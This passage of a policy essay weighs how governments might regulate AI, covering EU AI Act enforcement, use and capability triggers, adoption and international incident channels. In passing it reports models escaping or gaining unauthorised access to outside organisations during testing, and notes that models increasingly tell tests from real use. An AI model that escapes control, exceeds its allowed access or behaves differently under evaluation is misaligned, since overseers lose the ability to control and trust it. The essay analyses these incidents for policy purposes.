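Their first serious test concerns the summer's escapes. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

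The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research. The Commission argues that a developer's duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Some lawyers reply that both incidents happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market, so it is unclear how the powers apply to an unreleased model.

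Pistillo suggests a reading between these two. A company that puts an AI system to work internally would come under the Act, unless it developed and uses the system only for scientific research. Research and testing before that point would arguably fall outside it. But one of the routes Pistillo considers covers a company's own use only if it takes place in the EU, so a system used only in San Francisco might need to come under the Act by another route.

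On this reading, OpenAI could probably defend its tests of an unreleased model. The Next Web reports that one of the two models that broke out was Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. OpenAI would have more trouble defending its tests of Sol, because a company that sells a model in Europe has duties throughout that model's life, including during later tests.

Staffing and politics may limit the Commission as much as the law does. In July the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog". Soares says OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape, in May. President Trump has threatened tariffs over a European fine on Google, so a large penalty for OpenAI could cost European exporters more than it costs OpenAI.

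### Regulating use country by country

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can filter fraudulent messages and a bank can stop suspicious payments. On this view, the best regulators are those who already supervise banks, hospitals and roads.

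The best argument for this position is that local conditions differ. Suppose an AI tool misses 5% of the tumours on chest scans. In a hospital where a radiologist also reads every scan and catches four in five of the tool's misses, the miss rate falls to 1%. In a rural clinic with no radiologist it stays at 5%, which may still be far better than having nobody read the scan. A regulator might sensibly require a second reader in the hospital but not in the clinic, while a single worldwide rule would suit one of them badly. Bengio and colleagues also warn that risks may appear differently across countries because adoption, infrastructure and institutions differ.

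Some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias. Each conversation may matter little, but millions of them could shift what a society believes. They don't think wide use alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they consider the milder harms almost certain to be happening already.

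Rules on local use do nothing about an attack from abroad. They also need inspectors, whom many countries lack, and Kenya's enforcement was already weak in the case of Worldcoin. Detailed rules that a country can't enforce may delay careful companies, which apply for permission, more than careless ones.

### Speeding up adoption where it lags

In January 2026 OpenAI described a "capability overhang", a gap between what AI can already do and what people use it for. It argued that a few countries could pull ahead because they use AI for harder, multi-step work. Its response, a programme called Education for Countries, trains teachers and brings AI tools into national school systems. The first partners are in Europe, the Middle East, Central Asia and the Caribbean, according to TechRadar's *Put plainly...some countries are already using AI to solve harder problems*.

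The case for this is that delay also has victims, such as people hurt in crashes that safer taxis would have avoided and hospitals with nobody able to run defensive software. OpenAI found that some lower-income countries use advanced tools more than some wealthier ones. If that is right, a government may be able to increase AI use before its country becomes rich.

OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, because a student who learns on ChatGPT may later pay for it. The company also chose how to measure advanced use and did so with its own data. The argument may still be right, but a ministry should want evidence that pupils learn more, not just that they use the product more.

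Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, make a similar case for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. They think many governments waste effort trying to own a complete set of chips, data centres and models. They would rather a country picked two or three industries it is already good at and helped them use AI. Garment factories in Bangladesh could check fabric with cameras, and food processors in Kenya could use AI to improve storage and transport. Their evidence is that countries have mostly moved into industries close to the ones they already had. That makes the advice plausible, but it doesn't show that countries that followed such a plan did better than those that didn't.

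An economic model gives a more fundamental reason for caution. In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), faster adoption brings the benefits forward but also displaces more workers at once, and an economy can absorb only so many at a time. A simplified version compares instant adoption with one slower path. Let $B$ be the number of years of full benefit from each, with later years counting for less, and $C$ the cost of adjustment. The slower path is better if the technology is worth less per year than

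$$g^{*} = \frac{C_{\text{instant}} - C_{\text{slow}}}{B_{\text{instant}} - B_{\text{slow}}}.$$

Suppose instant adoption gives 20 years of benefit and costs $10 billion in lost work and retraining, while slower adoption gives 17 years and costs $4 billion. The break-even annual benefit, $g^{*}$, is then $6 billion divided by 3, or $2 billion. Instant adoption is the better choice for a technology worth $3 billion a year, but not for one worth $1 billion. If better retraining cut the two costs to $5 billion and $3.5 billion, $g^{*}$ would fall to $0.5 billion, and instant adoption would be better for both technologies. In this model, better preparation therefore makes fast adoption easier to justify, though nobody has measured these quantities for a real country.

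A high rate of adoption is also a poor target in itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models decisions inside firms, finds no general rule that favours deploying faster or waiting longer. A firm with a large AI system may be ahead, or it may have locked itself into a design that can't use next year's models. The same is true of a government that signs a ten-year contract to improve its place in a ranking.

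### Sharing approvals, incident reports and standards

Coordination is most attractive where countries would otherwise repeat the same work or the same accidents. Suppose one model of delivery robot covers 100,000 miles a month in each of ten countries, and a hidden fault injures someone once per million miles. Each country would wait ten months on average for its first injury. If each learned only from its own injuries, ten people would be hurt before all ten countries knew about the fault. But the first injury in any of the ten would come after about a month, and if the countries shared reports, a quick repair could prevent the other nine.

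Shared approvals would similarly help by sparing a company ten sets of tests. Kerry and Mishra also want countries to agree on compatible standards and evaluations so that national plans don't duplicate one another.

But sharing approvals can expose every country to the risks that the least careful one accepts. If any of the ten can approve the robot for all of them, the maker will apply wherever the tests are easiest. A common minimum standard is supposed to prevent this, but countries that want early deployment will push for a low one. Talks may also produce little more than an organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed up to a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as China presented itself as the leader of AI governance. The Next Web found that the plan gave few specifics.

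An agreement between the United States and China would matter most. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI with Beijing and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

The
 channel's value depends on whether anyone uses it during an emergency, and the two governments have published little about what they agreed. Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that when Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human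 control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this. Other countries also get no warning through a channel between two governments, so Brazil would still need someone to contact if an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory into Brazilian hospitals.

### Why it is hard to choose the right moment

All four positions face a problem of timing. Bengio and colleagues point out that rules may be premature if they assume fast deployment and too weak if they assume slow deployment. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

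Suppose 5% of a country's pupils use AI tutors and a new law takes three years to pass. When the law takes effect, 40% of pupils will use them if use doubles every year, but only 8% will if use rises by one percentage point a year. Legislators would probably want strict testing of the tutors in the first case and little more than a complaints procedure in the second, but they have to start drafting before they know how fast use will grow.

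The EU began work on the AI Act before ChatGPT existed. The duties it later added for general-purpose models now look well timed, but the duties for high-risk systems came too early, and the EU had to postpone them.

Legislators can pass a law early but delay its duties until a specified event, or trigger, occurs. They then don't have to guess the year, but they do have to choose what to measure.

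### A rule triggered by local use and a rule triggered by a test abroad

In a hypothetical country, few people use AI. In month 0, a testing institute abroad finds that a new model can break into a typical company network without human help. In month 9, somebody publishes an open-weight model that can do the same. In month 40, a tenth of the country's adults use a single AI service monthly.

The government wants to require hospitals to install urgent security updates within three days, and large AI services to publish their error rates in the local language. The update rule becomes necessary when attackers can get the open-weight model, and the error-rate rule when many people use the service.

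| Duty | Needed from | Start if a test abroad triggers it | Start if local use triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals install urgent updates | Month 9 | Month 0 | Month 40 |
| AI services publish error rates | Month 40 | Month 0 | Month 40 |

A rule triggered by use would leave the hospitals unprotected for 31 months. A rule triggered by capability would make AI services publish error rates 40 months before many people relied on them, and a small company might stay out of the country rather than comply. The country therefore needs both triggers, each used for the harm it suits.

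Europe already has a working use trigger. Under the Digital Services Act, an online service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, takes on extra duties to assess and reduce the risks it creates. On 31 August 2026 the Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot subject to these duties. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that ChatGPT averaged 159 million monthly users in the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold.

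OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, about nine months after the period in which it counted those users. A service that doubles its users every year grows by about 68% in nine months ($2^{0.75} \approx 1.68$). The EU would have needed a threshold of about 27 million users to have the duties in force by the time such a service reached 45 million.

The EU AI Act lets the Commission consider both capability test results and the number of users when it decides which models pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Röttger and colleagues propose that large providers report monthly users for each model. They argue that surveys would not work because people rarely know which model they are using. Their measure leaves out people whom AI affects only indirectly, since otherwise almost every internet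 user would count. If the Philippines set a user threshold based on this measure, a call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to a foreign bank's chatbot would not count towards it.

Capability triggers can also fail. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous model may pass. A foreign developer may also keep a result secret. A law could therefore include a deadline for hospitals to improve their defences, even if no institute had published a worrying test result by then.

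### What countries without frontier developers can do

The EU has struggled to get access to the best foreign models, including Claude Mythos, even though it is one of the world's largest markets. Smaller countries have less to bargain with. If 50,000 people in one of them pay $20 a month for an AI service, the company earns $12 million a year. If the government then demands safety tests that cost $15 million a year, the company will leave. If ten such countries accept the same tests, the company earns $120 million a year for the same $15 million cost and will probably stay.

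A single government can do more as a buyer. Without any new law, a health ministry that pays for an AI system can ask for incident reports, an independent test in its own hospitals, and patient records in a format that another supplier's system can read. Such a contract wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, because Anthropic had to obey its own government, but it could have required a tested replacement. Kerry and Mishra recommend using public procurement to bring AI into a few priority industries, and those contracts could include the same safety terms.

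Joint testing would address a gap that foreign developers have little reason to fill. Bengio and colleagues note that current models do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. Bolivia and Peru could jointly check whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice in Quechua, and each pay half the cost. They would need only ordinary access to the product. Testing for dangerous capabilities is harder, because it needs scarce experts and often a version of the model without its safeguards. The European Commission expects even the EU's new capacity for evaluating AI's cyber abilities to start work only in 2027.

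These measures don't give a small country any control over what happens inside a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. To get that control, it would have to persuade the host government or join a group of countries whose market is large enough that the companies would care about losing it.

### Evidence that would favour each position

The case for regulating developers would grow stronger if most serious incidents over the next few years began before release. To find out, investigators could record whether the model in each incident was in a test, in internal use or on sale. If nearly all the harm came from products on sale, governments would have reason to assign most regulatory staff to national rules on use. A court ruling on the research exemption would also affect which countries could regulate development. If judges let the Commission punish failures during tests in America, countries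 without developers could do so through their markets; otherwise, only the countries that host developers could.

The case for regulating use would be stronger if the same product caused very different amounts of harm in different places. Robotaxis could test this. Separate national safety tests would add little if Pony AI's cars had similar injury rates per mile in Guangzhou and Zagreb, but local testing would be well worth the delay if one city's rate were three times the other's.

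If a partner government introduced OpenAI's school programme in randomly chosen schools first, the results could show whether faster adoption helps. Better results in exams taken without AI, or better jobs a few years later, would support OpenAI's argument, but higher use of ChatGPT alone would not.

The strongest evidence for coordination would be accidents that a shared report could have prevented. If investigators in one country often found that a company had already fixed the same fault elsewhere without telling them, requiring companies to share reports would be useful and take little effort. The channel between the US and Chinese governments will be tested harder the next time an AI agent escapes in one country and reaches computers in the other. If officials use the channel within hours, other governments will have good reason to ask for a similar one. The channel will have added little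 if officials first learn of the escape from a company's blog, as officials in Brussels did in July.
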